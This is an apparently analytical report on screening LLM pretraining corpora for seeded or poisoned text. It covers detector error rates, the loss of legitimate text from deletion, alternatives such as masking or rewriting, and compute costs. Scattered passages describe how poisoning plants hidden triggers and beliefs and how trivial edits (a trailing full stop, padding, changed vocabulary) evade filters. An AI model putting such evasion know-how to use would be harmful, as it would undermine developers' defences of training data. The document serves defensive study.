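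The researchers tried three anomaly detectors, programs that learn what ordinary text in a collection looks like and flag whatever differs from it most. They ran each one on the requests, on the answers and on both together, and five of the nine combinations caught nothing. The best combination was CVDD (Context Vector Data Description) run on the answers alone, with 39% recall and 37% precision. Those figures imply a false-positive rate of about 1.3% and a likelihood ratio of about 30. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, its precision would be 0.03%.

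A language model also judged each record. Its precision was 1.7%, slightly below the 2% that random flagging would achieve, and it caught only about four of the planted records, too few to distinguish from chance. But it was asked to rate things like relevance, safety and confidentiality, not whether someone had planted the record, so the result is poor evidence of how a model would do if asked that directly.

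A likelihood ratio near 1 means a flag carries almost no information, and several simple methods have ratios in that range. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) uses perplexity, or unpredictability, to look for planted examples of step-by-step reasoning. A threshold that removed 15% of the planted examples also removed 18% of the clean ones. Ordinary quality filters do about as badly when used as detectors. *Anti-AI in the Wild* tracks the output of Poison Fountain, a service that feeds deliberately faulty code to AI crawlers. A public filtering pipeline for code discarded 6.4% of the faulty code and 5.0% of real code, a likelihood ratio of about 1.3.

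| Detector and test | Recall | False-positive rate | Likelihood ratio | Precision at 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example detector (assumed) | 90% | 0.1% | 900 | 0.9% |
| Han and colleagues, Tiny ImageNet | 50% | 0.06% | 820 | 0.8% |
| Han and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 96–100% | 0.55–1.0% | 96–181 | 0.1–0.2% |
| Furukawa and Oprea, best text detector | 39% | 1.3% | 30 | 0.03% |
| Li and colleagues, average of 19 set-ups | 98.4% | 5.4% | 18 | 0.02% |
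| *Anti-AI in the Wild*, code filters | 6.4% | 5.0% | 1.3 | 0.001% |
| Furukawa and Oprea, language-model judge | 4% | 4.6% | 0.9 | 0.001% |
| *Thought-Transfer*, perplexity | 15% | 18% | 0.8 | 0.001% |

None of these results comes from screening a web corpus for seeded text, so the table is a rough guide based on related problems. The performance assumed for the example detector seems generous, since its likelihood ratio is about 30 times that of the best text detector in the table.

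Reaching the required false-positive rate isn't impossible, though. Most of these detectors had no examples of the attack they were looking for, and a developer who knows of a particular campaign can train on its text. The tests are also too small to reveal a very low false-positive rate. With 49,500 clean images, a single mistake is a rate of about 20 in a million, which is more than the 9 in a million that the middle level requires for 50% precision.

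Many papers don't report the most important number, the false-positive rate at the threshold the filter would actually use. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026, preprint) surveyed 21 published evaluations of filters that screen documents a chatbot retrieves while answering a question, and 12 of them omitted this rate. In the paper's own tests of several filters, the rates ranged from 0.3% to 42%, and one filter designed to reach 1% came out at 10.3%. The filter with the 0.3% rate used perplexity and missed every original passage from one well-known attack, so its low false-positive rate was of no use against that attack.

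A developer also cannot rely on a ranking score, the chance that a detector rates a random poisoned document as more suspicious than a random clean one. Kumar and Sahaym padded poisoned medical passages with shuffled words until they were as long as the clean ones, then ran their own detector on them. Its ranking score was still 0.953, but at its normal threshold it missed 98.6% of the poisoned passages. It had missed none before the padding. A developer choosing a detector for a training corpus would need its false positive and false negative rates, measured at the threshold in use and against an attacker who has had the chance to adapt.

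A trivial change to the text can be enough to evade a filter. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, public filters removed 83.6% of the junk text that crawler traps produce. After the researchers added a full stop to the end of each paragraph, the filters removed 8.1%.

### What low precision leaves open

A detector with a precision of 0.9% may still be worth running. Low precision means that most flags are wrong, but it doesn't establish that acting on them would be a mistake.

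If the developer deletes everything the example detector flags, the corpus at the middle level loses 0.1% of its legitimate documents and 90% of its seeded ones. Developers already accept far larger losses from their ordinary filters.

At the lowest level, precision is only 0.002%, so the detector flags about 53,000 legitimate documents for every planted one. Deleting everything it flags could still stop the attack, because only 25 of the attacker's 250 documents would remain, and in the trigger experiments even 100 were too few. An attacker who knew the detector's recall could plant 2,500 documents instead, so that 250 remained after deletion. The protection would therefore last only as long as planting more text was difficult or risky.

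High recall does not guarantee that an attack will fail either. In one of Li and colleagues' set-ups, their method removed 91% of the poison, but the attack still succeeded about 94% of the time, as often as before. To find out why, they removed only the poison the method had detected, kept all the clean examples, and trained a model on the remaining data. The attack still succeeded 79% of the time. When they also removed the 9% of the poison that the method had missed, it succeeded less than 2% of the time. On Tiny ImageNet, by contrast, Han and colleagues removed only half the poison and the attack's success rate fell from 30% to 10%, though that is a drop from six successes in 20 trials to two.

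The benefit of a deletion therefore depends on how many seeded documents remain and how many the attack needs. The formula for precision includes neither number, and it also leaves out the harm of losing a legitimate document. If that harm is close to zero, a developer can tolerate a large number of wrong flags.

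## What is lost when legitimate text is discarded?

Deleting 12 million legitimate documents would probably not measurably harm a model if the example detector's mistakes were spread evenly across the corpus. It could do real damage if most of the documents came from one subject, which is more likely with a detector of seeded text.

### The loss by volume

The 12 million documents contain 15 billion tokens, or roughly 125,000 books of 90,000 words each. That is more text than the smallest model in Souly and colleagues' trigger experiments normally trained on. But it is 0.1% of the example corpus, and a developer who wants to train on the full 15 trillion tokens can repeat some of the remaining documents.

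O'Brien and colleagues tested a much larger loss. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion tokens were web text. The last 50 billion, used for the annealing phase, were half web text and half academic papers, encyclopedia articles and question-and-answer material.

The first stage of the filter is a list of terms. To build it, the researchers had Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on the kind of biology they wanted to remove. They kept a term only if such papers accounted for at least 40% of its appearances in their collection of biology papers. The list includes the names of many viruses and laboratory methods, but also "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine". Any document with two or more listed terms goes to the second stage, a classifier trained on 198,184 labelled documents.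 The classifier reads a long document in pieces and flags the whole document if any piece scores above a threshold. The researchers set this threshold at 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1 because they preferred removing too much to removing too little.

The researchers' "strong filter" skips the classifier and removes every document the list flags, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents, or about 35 million. Most of these were probably harmless. When the researchers ran both stages with the classifier's threshold at 0.5, the filter removed only 0.94% of the documents. If those are roughly the documents that matter, the strong filter wrongly removed about 7.5% of the corpus, 75 times the share that the example detector would wrongly remove. This is a rough estimate because nobody labelled the corpus.

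The table gives the models' scores in percent. "Terms" means the list alone, and "both" means the list followed by the classifier at the low threshold. The biothreat column averages two tests of the knowledge the filter was meant to remove, on which guessing would score 25%. The other tests cover general knowledge (MMLU), physical common sense (PIQA), predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA) and choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag).

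| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Biothreat | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag | Average of the four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 39.7 | 44.9 | 76.4 | 47.1 | 55.8 | 56.1 |
| Terms | Terms | 29.9 | 43.2 | 75.7 | 47.3 | 55.9 | 55.5 |
| Terms | Both | 30.4 | 44.8 | 76.9 | 54.1 | 55.8 | 57.9 |
| Both | Both | 30.5 | 43.9 | 78.4 | 51.8 | 55.4 | 57.4 |
| Both | Terms | 31.0 | 43.2 | 77.2 | 48.9 | 55.7 | 56.2 |

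The strong filter lowered the general average by about half a point, while the other three filtered models scored slightly higher than the unfiltered one. Most of that gain comes from LAMBADA, and it is hard to see why removing virology text would help a model guess the last word of a passage. The researchers seem to have trained one model per setting, so the gain is probably chance variation between training runs. Without LAMBADA, the filtered models score from 0.8 points below the unfiltered model to 0.2 points above it.

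The strong filter's largest loss was 1.7 points, on MMLU. Some loss on MMLU is intended, because it includes questions on virology and genetics. But the researchers count only four of its 57 subjects as biology. If every subject counted equally, scores on those four would have to fall by an average of 24 points to explain the whole drop, so the filter may also have slightly lowered scores in other subjects, perhaps medicine.

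The filtered models repeated a small part of their data to reach the same 550 billion tokens, so the comparison measures the loss of variety, not of quantity. A developer who topped up the example corpus would face the same kind of loss. The evidence is limited because the models are small by current standards and four benchmarks can miss a lot. O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text may change a model's behaviour in ways that standard benchmarks don't cover. Still, if a filter can wrongly discard several percent of a corpus while lowering benchmark scores by about half a point, the effect of an evenly spread loss of 0.1% should be far too small to detect.

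### Damage to neighbouring subjects

Deeper cuts cause visible harm, mostly in subjects close to the one removed. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They used a classifier to rank documents in FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages, by medical content, then deleted from the top until 20% of the tokens were gone. On labelled test documents, this cut caught 99% of the medical ones at a precision of 45%, so more than half of the deleted documents were about something else. They chose the cut for its high recall. The threshold that best balanced precision and recall would have left in 15% of the medical documents.

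They then trained models with between 113 million and 1.03 billion parameters on the remaining text. On general text, the filtered models did slightly better than unfiltered ones. This is weak reassurance, because the test used only the kind of documents that pass the filter, and the filtered models had trained on more of those. Results on exam questions outside medicine and biology also changed little.

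Filtering out medical text also weakened the models' knowledge of biology. On biology exam questions, the filtered models typically gave each token of the correct answer a probability 26% to 39% lower than an unfiltered model did. In medicine, it was 71% to 75% lower. On the researchers' logarithmic scale, biology lost roughly a quarter to a third as much as medicine. Wrong deletions don't explain all of the loss in biology, because medical articles also teach some biology and a perfect filter would have removed them too.

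Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, also removed medical text, and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. They used a balanced threshold for most of their experiments. Their largest filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, but showed no noticeable loss in other sciences or the humanities and at most a small loss in biology. They also tried lower thresholds, which remove more medical text but also more non-medical text. According to Glarou and Jaggi's summary of these tests, lower thresholds make even a weak classifier effective but reduce performance in all areas.

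Deleting documents can also make a model harder to train later. Rathi and Radford taught their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model trained without medical documents generalised badly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. Exam scores would not have revealed this problem. Developers also use post-training to teach a model how to talk about itself. Removing much of the writing about AI might interfere with that in a similar way, although nobody has tested this.

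Some evidence suggests that a model can benefit from seeing bad text. O'Brien and colleagues discuss experiments by two other groups in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained with it. They suggest that filtering works well against precise knowledge, which comes from a few documents, but less well against general tendencies such as rudeness. A planted persona is closer to a tendency than to a fact. Sincere stories about deceitful machines may therefore help a model to recognise deceit. If so, deleting them would weaken that ability as well as shrink the corpus.

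All of these filters target subjects that are common in the corpus, so their precision is a poor guide to how precise a filter for seeded text would be. Glarou and Jaggi's figures imply that about 9% of FineWeb-Edu is medical, if medical documents are of average length. The filter's false-positive rate is then about 12%, and its likelihood ratio is about 8. At the middle seeding level, a detector with the same error rates would have a precision of 0.008% and would wrongly flag more than 1.4 billion documents. They also used a stricter threshold, with 51% recall and 94% precision, to select documents for another purpose. Its likelihood ratio is about 150, which would give a precision of about 0.15% on seeded text at the middle level.

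### When the mistakes fall on one subject

A seeding detector's mistakes will tend to fall on honest writing about the subjects that seeders choose. The damage to a subject depends on three numbers: the overall false-positive rate *f*, the share *q* of all false positives that fall in the subject, and the share *s* of the legitimate corpus that the subject makes up. Then:

share of the subject lost = *f* × *q* / *s*

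Suppose seeders mostly write about AI assistants, and legitimate writing about AI is 0.5% of the example corpus, or 60 million documents. The 0.5% is a guess. If all 12 million false positives are among those documents, the developer loses a fifth of the corpus's legitimate writing about AI. The table gives the loss for other cases, with *f* at 0.1%.

| Subject's share of the corpus | Documents | If 10% of false positives fall there | If 50% do | If all do |
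|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 million | 0.2% | 1% | 2% |
| 0.5% | 60 million | 2% | 10% | 20% |
| 0.1% | 12 million | 10% | 50% | 100% |

A detector's overall precision doesn't show whether its wrong flags are concentrated in one subject, because the number of wrong flags is the same either way. Average benchmark scores may not reveal the resulting loss either. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, scores on general questions barely changed while biology scores clearly fell. To detect such a loss, a developer would have to test the trained model on the subject at risk.

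Losing a fifth of a subject is much milder than losing 99% of it, as in the medical experiments. The other 48 million documents would hold about 60 billion tokens, and most facts appear in more than one place. A fact stated in five documents would disappear only if the detector flagged all five, and the chance of that would be about 1 in 3,000 if it flagged a random fifth of the documents. But documents that say similar things in similar words tend to get similar scores, so a detector that wrongly flags one account of an event may well flag the others.

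For the same reason, the surviving documents would be a biased sample. The flagged fifth would contain the honest writing that looks most like planted text, perhaps stories about deceitful machines and newspaper articles that quote propaganda to refute it. In the Citroën example, if a detector learned from planted praise and also deleted sincere praise, the remaining reviews would be less favourable than the ones people wrote. An attacker could exploit this by planting crude imitations of the writing they wanted a developer to delete.

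A detector's mistakes can cluster around one topic. O'Brien and colleagues sampled the documents their strong filter had removed and found that web pages about COVID-19 were a common source of false positives. Even their two-stage filter removed a news report on oil prices that mentioned the Omicron variant and a Wikipedia article about a basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short. The labels may be part of the cause, because the researchers told the language model that labeled the classifier's training examples to lean towards flagging technical text about COVID.

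The filter also mistakenly removed text unrelated to biology, such as a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering. Most of the documents it removed from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, were probably false positives. These examples come from a small sample, so they show what kinds of mistakes occur but not how often.

### Uneven removal across languages and groups

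The same sample included English-to-French translation exercises. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that their classifier handled such documents badly because they had trained it only on English. A seeding detector built mainly from English examples could have the same weakness, and the weakness would barely show in its average error rate. Suppose the false-positive rate is 1% instead of 0.1% in the smaller language described earlier, which has 120 million documents. The developer would lose 1.2 million of them, ten times the intended share, but the overall false-positive rate would rise only from 0.1% to 0.109%.

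Filtering by a list of suspect websites can also remove more legitimate text in some languages than in others. Deleting every match in Brandizzi's count of Pravda network pages would probably have removed a good deal of genuine journalism in Ukrainian and Slovak, but very little in English.

This problem has been documented for longer in filters for toxic or otherwise harmful text. O'Brien and colleagues list cultural bias among the known faults of such filters and cite four earlier studies of it. None of those studies concerned seeded text, but detectors for it could develop the same bias. A detector trained on known campaigns may learn incidental features of their text, such as awkward translation or a region's political vocabulary, and then flag sincere authors who write the same way.

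### Whether later training can restore the loss

A developer who discovers the damage after pretraining could train the model further on the missing text. The evidence on how well this works is mixed and depends on what the researchers measured.

Glarou and Jaggi trained their filtered models further on medical papers. After only about 120,000 tokens, equivalent to about a hundred documents in the example corpus, the 521-million-parameter model predicted unseen medical papers as well as an unfiltered model did, but it was no better at medical exam questions than before. It had probably learned how medical papers are written but very few of the facts in them.

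O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on far more text about the removed subject, about 300 million tokens, but the models still scored below the unfiltered one on the knowledge tests. This pleased the researchers, who wanted the knowledge to stay missing even if someone tried to retrain the model. The same durability would be a problem for a developer who had removed a subject by mistake. A partial loss should be easier to repair, since a model trained on four fifths of the legitimate writing about AI would already have some knowledge of the subject.

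The developer could also supply the missing documents when the model answers a question, for instance through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on biology questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Supplying documents this way restores facts one at a time, so it would do less for a model whose general picture of a subject had become lopsided.

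### Alternatives to deletion

Deleting a flagged document is the simplest response, but a developer can also show it to the model less often, rewrite it, or hide only the suspicious passage. The table compares these options at the middle level, where the example detector flags 12 million legitimate documents and 108,000 of the 120,000 seeded ones.

| Action on flagged documents | Seeded documents still effective | Cost in legitimate text |
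|---|---|---|
| Delete | 12,000 | 15 billion tokens |
| Show half as often | 66,000 | equivalent to 7.5 billion tokens |
| Hide one 50-token passage in each | 12,000, if the passage contains all the seeded text | 0.6 billion tokens |
| Rewrite | 84,000, for planted beliefs | perhaps a third of the claims in 15 billion tokens |

**Showing documents less often**, or down-weighting, halves the loss of legitimate text in this example but also halves the benefit, so with a single threshold the trade-off is no better than with deletion. Down-weighting is more useful if the developer reduces the weight more for documents that the detector scores as more suspicious. A simple version would be to keep flagged documents in the corpus but never repeat them. A planted page with a high quality score would then appear once instead of up to seven times, and no legitimate page would be removed entirely.

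These calculations assume that a document's influence is proportional to how often it appears in training. That may be wrong for hidden triggers, where 250 planted documents worked and 100 did not. Deleting the flagged documents would leave 25 of the original 250, while halving their weight would leave the equivalent of about 137, which is between 100 and 250.

**Hiding a passage** makes the most sense when the seeded text is a small part of a page. If an attacker spread the middle level's planted tokens over 3 million blog comments, deleting every correctly flagged page would discard about 3.2 billion tokens of other people's articles, on top of the 15 billion lost through false positives. Rathi and Radford tested two ways of hiding individual tokens. With loss masking, the model still reads the unwanted tokens as context for the rest of the page but is not trained to predict them. Removal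 also replaces them with a blank marker, so the model never sees them.

Loss masking should work well against hidden triggers. The attack teaches the model to continue the trigger phrase with gibberish, and a model that is never trained to predict the gibberish doesn't learn to produce it. Masking is less certain to work against planted beliefs, because the model still processes the hidden claim as context. Rathi and Radford point out that a model might learn something about unwanted tokens from seeing them in context, so they also tried removing them.

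In Rathi and Radford's experiments, hiding tokens did less collateral damage than deleting documents. They trained 521-million-parameter models with between 3% and 50% of all tokens filtered out. When both methods reduced medical ability equally, the models trained with hidden tokens were better at predicting biology papers. Glarou and Jaggi's results support this less strongly. They compared document deletion with Rathi and Radford's token-hiding method, and the table shows how much worse each model became at exam questions than an unfiltered model of the same size. Higher numbers mean more damage, on a logarithmic scale.

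| Model (parameters) | Deleting documents: medicine | Deleting documents: biology | Hiding tokens: medicine | Hiding tokens: biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.39 | 0.49 | 2.39 | 0.80 |
| 224 million | 1.24 | 0.30 | 2.47 | 0.61 |
| 521 million | 1.37 | 0.40 | 2.61 | 0.72 |
| 1.03 billion | 1.27 | 0.44 | 3.04 | 1.01 |

Hiding tokens did more damage than deletion to both medicine and biology, and the ratio between the two was almost the same for both methods at every size. The two papers don't strictly contradict each other, because Rathi and Radford compared the methods at equal medical damage and measured how well models predicted papers, while Glarou and Jaggi used exam questions and one setting per model. But the advantage of hiding tokens may be smaller than Rathi and Radford's results suggest.

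The method also requires a detector that can find the planted words within a page. To label medical tokens, Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a language model's internal activity into many features, each with a rough meaning. They found 600 medical features and marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, or if it was next to a marked token and activated at least one. Researchers probably could not find similar features for planted text, because the word "comfortable" means the same in a sincere review of a Citroën as in a planted one. A developer could more easily hide whole comments if the extraction software recorded where each one began and ended.

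**Rewriting** keeps a flagged document in the corpus in a different form. In tests by Graf and colleagues, it removed passages that repeat an instruction many times, as well as the nonsense strings mentioned earlier, but about two thirds of the planted brand claims survived. This is to be expected, since a faithful rewrite should keep what a document says and discard only the odd wording.

Rewriting is therefore a weak defence against planted beliefs. Of the 108,000 seeded documents flagged at the middle level, about 72,000 would keep their claims, and the detector would miss another 12,000. Rewriting also does some harm to honest text. Graf and colleagues did not measure how often sincere claims survive, but if the rate is the same as for planted ones, about a third of the claims in the 12 million wrongly flagged documents would disappear.

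Rewriting flagged documents could be almost as effective against hidden triggers as deleting them, and it would preserve most of the legitimate text. A developer might rewrite every document to reach the triggers that the detector misses as well. But a language model would then have to generate 15 trillion tokens, which takes far more computing than running a small classifier over the original text.

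## How much computing does it take to read the whole corpus?

A small classifier can read the example corpus with well under 1% of the computing needed to train a large model on it. The computing required grows in proportion to the detector's size, so a detector as large as the model itself would need about a third as much as the training run. These figures count only arithmetic operations, and real screening runs have occupied far more hardware than one would expect from them.

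### The cost formula

A language model processes text mostly by multiplying numbers by its parameters and adding up the results. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so reading takes about 2 operations per parameter per token. Training takes about 6, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust every parameter, which takes about twice as many operations as reading. O'Brien and colleagues use the same total of 6, which they take from Kaplan et al. (2020). (They put the adjustment step at 2 operations, which must be a slip, since 2 and 2 don't make 6.)

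Suppose a detector with *d* parameters reads every token once, and a model with *m* parameters then trains on the same *T* tokens:

screening cost / training cost = (2 × *d* × *T*) / (6 × *m* × *T*) = *d* / (3 × *m*)

The size of the corpus cancels out. Screening with an 8-billion-parameter detector takes 8/210, or 3.8%, as much computing as training a 70-billion-parameter model, whether the corpus has 1 trillion tokens or 15 trillion. For large models that use only some of their parameters for each token, *m* is the number in use, so screening takes a larger share.

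The formula also explains why a detector can be practical for one developer and impractical for another. Rathi and Radford used a 9-billion-parameter model to label medical tokens in a sample of text, but they considered it "prohibitively expensive" to run on the whole corpus. Their largest language model had 1.8 billion parameters, so labelling the corpus would have taken about 1.7 times as much computing as training the model. For a 70-billion-parameter model, labelling would have taken about 4% as much computing as training. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) did use a detector larger than their model, scoring web text for harmful content with a 7-billion-parameter model and then training a 1.7-billion-parameter one. For any text that both models read once, the scoring took about 1.4 times as much computing as the training.

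The true share can differ from *d*/(3*m*) for three reasons:

- **The detector may read text that the model never sees.** According to Essential AI's *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), DCLM's developers kept only the top-scoring 10% of documents in their last filtering step. A detector placed just before that step would read ten times as much text, and the 3.8% would become 38%. Directly after text extraction, Dolma 3 had 26 times as many documents as after cleaning. If they were of average length, the 8-billion-parameter detector would cost about as much as the training run.
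- **The developer may screen more than once.** A detector trained on one campaign may be useless against the next. Screening the whole corpus again every month for a year, with the same 8-billion-parameter detector, would take 46% as much computing as training.
- **The model may read some documents several times.** The detector needs to read each one only once, which lowers its share.

### Detector cost by size

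The table applies the formula to the example corpus and a 70-billion-parameter model. Training that model would take 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

| Detector | Operations | Share of training | H100 hours | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 395-million-parameter encoder | 1.2 × 10²² | 0.2% | 5,900 | $16,000 |
| 8-billion-parameter language model | 2.4 × 10²³ | 3.8% | 120,000 | $330,000 |
| 70-billion-parameter language model | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 33% | 1.05 million | $2.9 million |

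(An encoder is a model built to analyse text rather than to write it. The size in the table is that of ModernBERT-large, the classifier in O'Brien and colleagues' filter.)

The last two columns depend on the speed and price of the hardware. O'Brien and colleagues trained on Nvidia's H100, a common graphics processor (GPU) for this work, and measured 558 trillion operations per second per chip, or 56% of its rated maximum. At that speed, the 8-billion-parameter detector's 2.4 × 10²³ operations would take one GPU 430 million seconds, or about 120,000 hours. A thousand GPUs would finish in five days.

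The table uses $2.74 per GPU-hour, the mid-October level of an index of actual rentals in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised rate in the same article is $3.53, which would raise the bill to about $420,000. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* gives an on-demand rate of $4.50 at one provider, Nebius, from 1 October, which would raise the bill to about $540,000. These prices date quickly, since H100 rents have risen about 35% since January, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

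A word-count classifier takes millions of times less computing. The best-known one, fastText, stores a short list of numbers for each word, averages the lists over a document and scores the result. At perhaps 200 operations per token, the whole example corpus would take 3 × 10¹⁵ operations, which can be done without a GPU. If one virtual processor handles 100,000 tokens a second, which is a guess, the job takes about 42,000 processor-hours. At the new Nebius rate of 1.5 cents an hour, that costs a little over $600, not counting memory.

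However, a classifier that uses so little computing can be much less accurate. *Essential-Web* tested fastText on a sample of 104 million web pages, including 16,199 from known mathematics sites. At one threshold, it found 74.6% of the mathematics pages and flagged 3.8% of the sample. To find 98.5% of them, it had to flag 47.9% of the sample. Filtering by labels from a 32-billion-parameter language model found 98.0% while flagging 0.5%. *Essential-Web* describes its fastText classifiers as simple baselines, and other projects have improved theirs by retraining them in several rounds. But seeded text would probably be harder for a word-count classifier to find, because text such as a planted car review lacks the distinctive vocabulary of mathematics.

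Among detectors that read words in context, larger ones aren't always better. Rathi and Radford compared classifiers by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. ModernBERT-large scored 0.794 at labelling medical tokens. A model a sixth of its size, with 65 million parameters, scored 0.808; they had trained it on educational web pages. A pair of 61-million-parameter models, one reading forwards and the other backwards, scored 0.830. A developer might therefore save more by training a small model on suitable text than by renting cheaper hardware.

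### What one large classification run took

*Essential-Web v1.0* describes using a 0.5-billion-parameter model to label 23.6 billion web documents by subject, type of page, difficulty and quality. The documents total 24 trillion tokens, more than the example corpus. The job took about a week on 512 AMD MI300X GPUs, or roughly 90,000 GPU-hours. A seeding detector of the same size would have had to read the same amount of text.

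The formula gives 2.4 × 10²² operations for this job, or about 12,000 hours at the H100 speed used above. The real run took more than seven times as long, largely because the model wrote its labels as text, which requires a separate pass through its parameters for every token. The team measured the speed of several arrangements, and the table scales each measurement to the example corpus of 12 billion documents.

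| Model | Instructions in the prompt | Output per document | Documents per second per GPU | GPU-hours for 12 billion documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion parameters | Full | 791 tokens | 1.4 | 2.4 million |
| 0.5 billion | Full | 791 tokens | 5.1 | 660,000 |
| 0.5 billion | Full | 51 tokens | 51 | 65,000 |
| 0.5 billion (as used) | None | 51 tokens | 70 | 47,000 |
| 0.5 billion | None | Scores only | 189 | 18,000 |

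The example corpus's documents are about a quarter longer than *Essential-Web*'s, so the true figures would be somewhat higher. Replacing the large model with one 64 times smaller made the job only 3.6 times faster, and shortening the answers made it another ten times faster. A developer who asks a language model to explain its verdict on every document could therefore need many times more computing than the formula predicts. A classifier that returns only a score comes within a factor of about three of the prediction.

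The small model was nearly as accurate as the 32-billion-parameter model whose labels it had learned from. On random pages, its agreement with two stronger models was 0.71, compared with 0.74 for the 32-billion-parameter model, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But producing those labels also took a lot of computing. The 32-billion-parameter model labelled about 104.6 million pages, which would take at least 21,000 GPU-hours at 1.4 pages a second.

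Stored results can make later screening much cheaper. *Essential-Web* was released with its labels, so anyone can select all the mathematics pages without running a model. If a developer learned of a campaign confined to one subject, and labels like these narrowed the example corpus to 0.5% of its text, running a 70-billion-parameter detector on that part would cost about $14,000. This search would miss any planted text labeled with other subjects, such as a car recommendation in the comments on a recipe.

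The team also suggests keeping each document's embedding, the list of numbers a model uses to represent it. With 1,000 numbers per document at two bytes each, the embeddings of 12 billion documents would fill 24 terabytes, and a simple new detector could score them all with almost no computing. But the developer fixes the embeddings before knowing what to look for, so they may leave out whatever distinguishes the next campaign.

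### The computing bill for *Deep Ignorance*

O'Brien and colleagues give the most detailed account of how much computing a filter took to build and run. The table covers their most compute-intensive version, which ran both the term list and the classifier on the pretraining and the annealing text.

| Item | Operations | Share of the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation from Llama 3.3 70B | 4.45 × 10¹⁹ | 17% |
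| Generating synthetic data with Llama 3.3 70B | 1.33 × 10²⁰ | 51% |
| Training the classifier | 6.08 × 10¹⁸ | 2% |
| Classifying pretraining documents | 6.92 × 10¹⁹ | 26% |
| Classifying annealing documents | 7.77 × 10¹⁸ | 3% |
| **Total** | **2.62 × 10²⁰** | |

The "distillation" is presumably the large Llama model's labelling of about 75,000 web pages. The synthetic data were probably scientific papers rewritten as lectures, exams and articles, so that the classifier would recognise the same knowledge in other forms. The paper elsewhere names an 8-billion-parameter Llama as the model that did the rewriting, so the figure for synthetic data may be too high.

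Training one of their 6.9-billion-parameter models took 3.14 × 10²² operations, and the filter would take 0.83% as many. They measured about 8.3 operations per parameter per token, rather than the standard 6, mainly because their software repeated some calculations to save memory. At the standard rate, the filter's share would be about 1.2%.

About 70% of the computing went into creating the classifier, and that part doesn't grow with the corpus. If the rest grew in proportion to the text, the same filter would take about 2.3 × 10²¹ operations on the example corpus, less than 0.04% of the operations needed to train a 70-billion-parameter model.

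The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100s, or 2,880 GPU-hours, and training took about 15,600. Filtering therefore used 18% as much GPU time as training, though only 0.83% as many operations. Even if the 2,880 hours covered every line of the table, each GPU averaged only about 25 trillion operations per second, less than a twentieth of its speed in training. If they covered only the classification, the average was about 7 trillion.

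The paper doesn't explain the gap, but several causes are likely. O'Brien and colleagues ran the term list on CPUs and left that work out of the count because they considered it very small, but the GPUs may have stood idle during that stage. A small classifier also finishes each batch so quickly that loading and preparing the text can take longer than the calculation. The researchers trained the classifier in 32-bit arithmetic, which is much slower on an H100 than the 16-bit arithmetic usual for language models. If they also ran it in 32-bit, that would account for part of the gap.

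The 18% is the better guide for budgeting, because a developer pays for GPUs whether or not they are busy. The 0.83% is closer to what careful engineering could achieve. The difference matters less for a larger model. If the 2,880 hours grew in proportion to the corpus, screening 15 trillion tokens would take about 79,000 GPU-hours and cost about $215,000. Those hours are 2.5% of the roughly 3.1 million GPU-hours needed to train a 70-billion-parameter model.

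### How a cascade saves computing

O'Brien and colleagues' two-stage filter is a cascade. A detector that takes a lot of compute checks only the documents flagged by a filter that takes little, and the pipeline acts on a document only if both flag it. A developer can add more stages in the same way, ending with people who review a small number of documents.

If the cheap filter has *c* parameters and passes on a share *p* of the text, the cost becomes:

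screening cost / training cost = (*c* + *p* × *d*) / (3 × *m*)

Suppose the first filter is a term list or word-count classifier, so that *c* is practically zero, and it sends 10% of the example corpus to an 8-billion-parameter detector. The detector then needs 12,000 GPU-hours instead of 120,000, and the cost falls from $330,000 to $33,000.

The lightweight filter saves more computing if it can pass on fewer documents without losing its targets. O'Brien and colleagues' list had 98.2% recall in testing and passed on 8.4% of the pretraining documents. The *Essential-Web* team's fastText classifier had to pass on nearly half of all pages to reach similar recall for mathematics, which would only halve the computing needed for the next stage.

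Later stages don't check documents that the low-compute filter clears as harmless, so an attacker who evades that filter also avoids the compute-intensive detector. If the filter is a published list of terms, using different words may be enough to evade it.

### When the stages share their mistakes

A cascade can also reduce false positives, but by how much depends on whether its stages make the same mistakes. Two relations always hold:

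overall recall = filter's recall × detector's recall on the seeded documents that the filter passes on

overall false-positive rate = filter's false-positive rate × detector's false-positive rate on the legitimate documents that the filter passes on

A developer can multiply the rates measured separately for each stage only if the two stages' errors are independent. In that case, the detector has the same recall and false-positive rate on the documents the first stage passes to it as it would on the whole corpus. Multiplying the recalls requires independence among seeded documents, and multiplying the false-positive rates requires it among legitimate documents.

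Suppose the example detector, with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate, runs only on documents that pass a low-compute filter with 98% recall and a 10% false-positive rate. If their errors are independent, the combined recall is 0.98 × 0.90 = 88.2%, and the combined false-positive rate is 0.10 × 0.001 = 0.01%. At the middle seeding level, precision rises from 0.9% to 8%.

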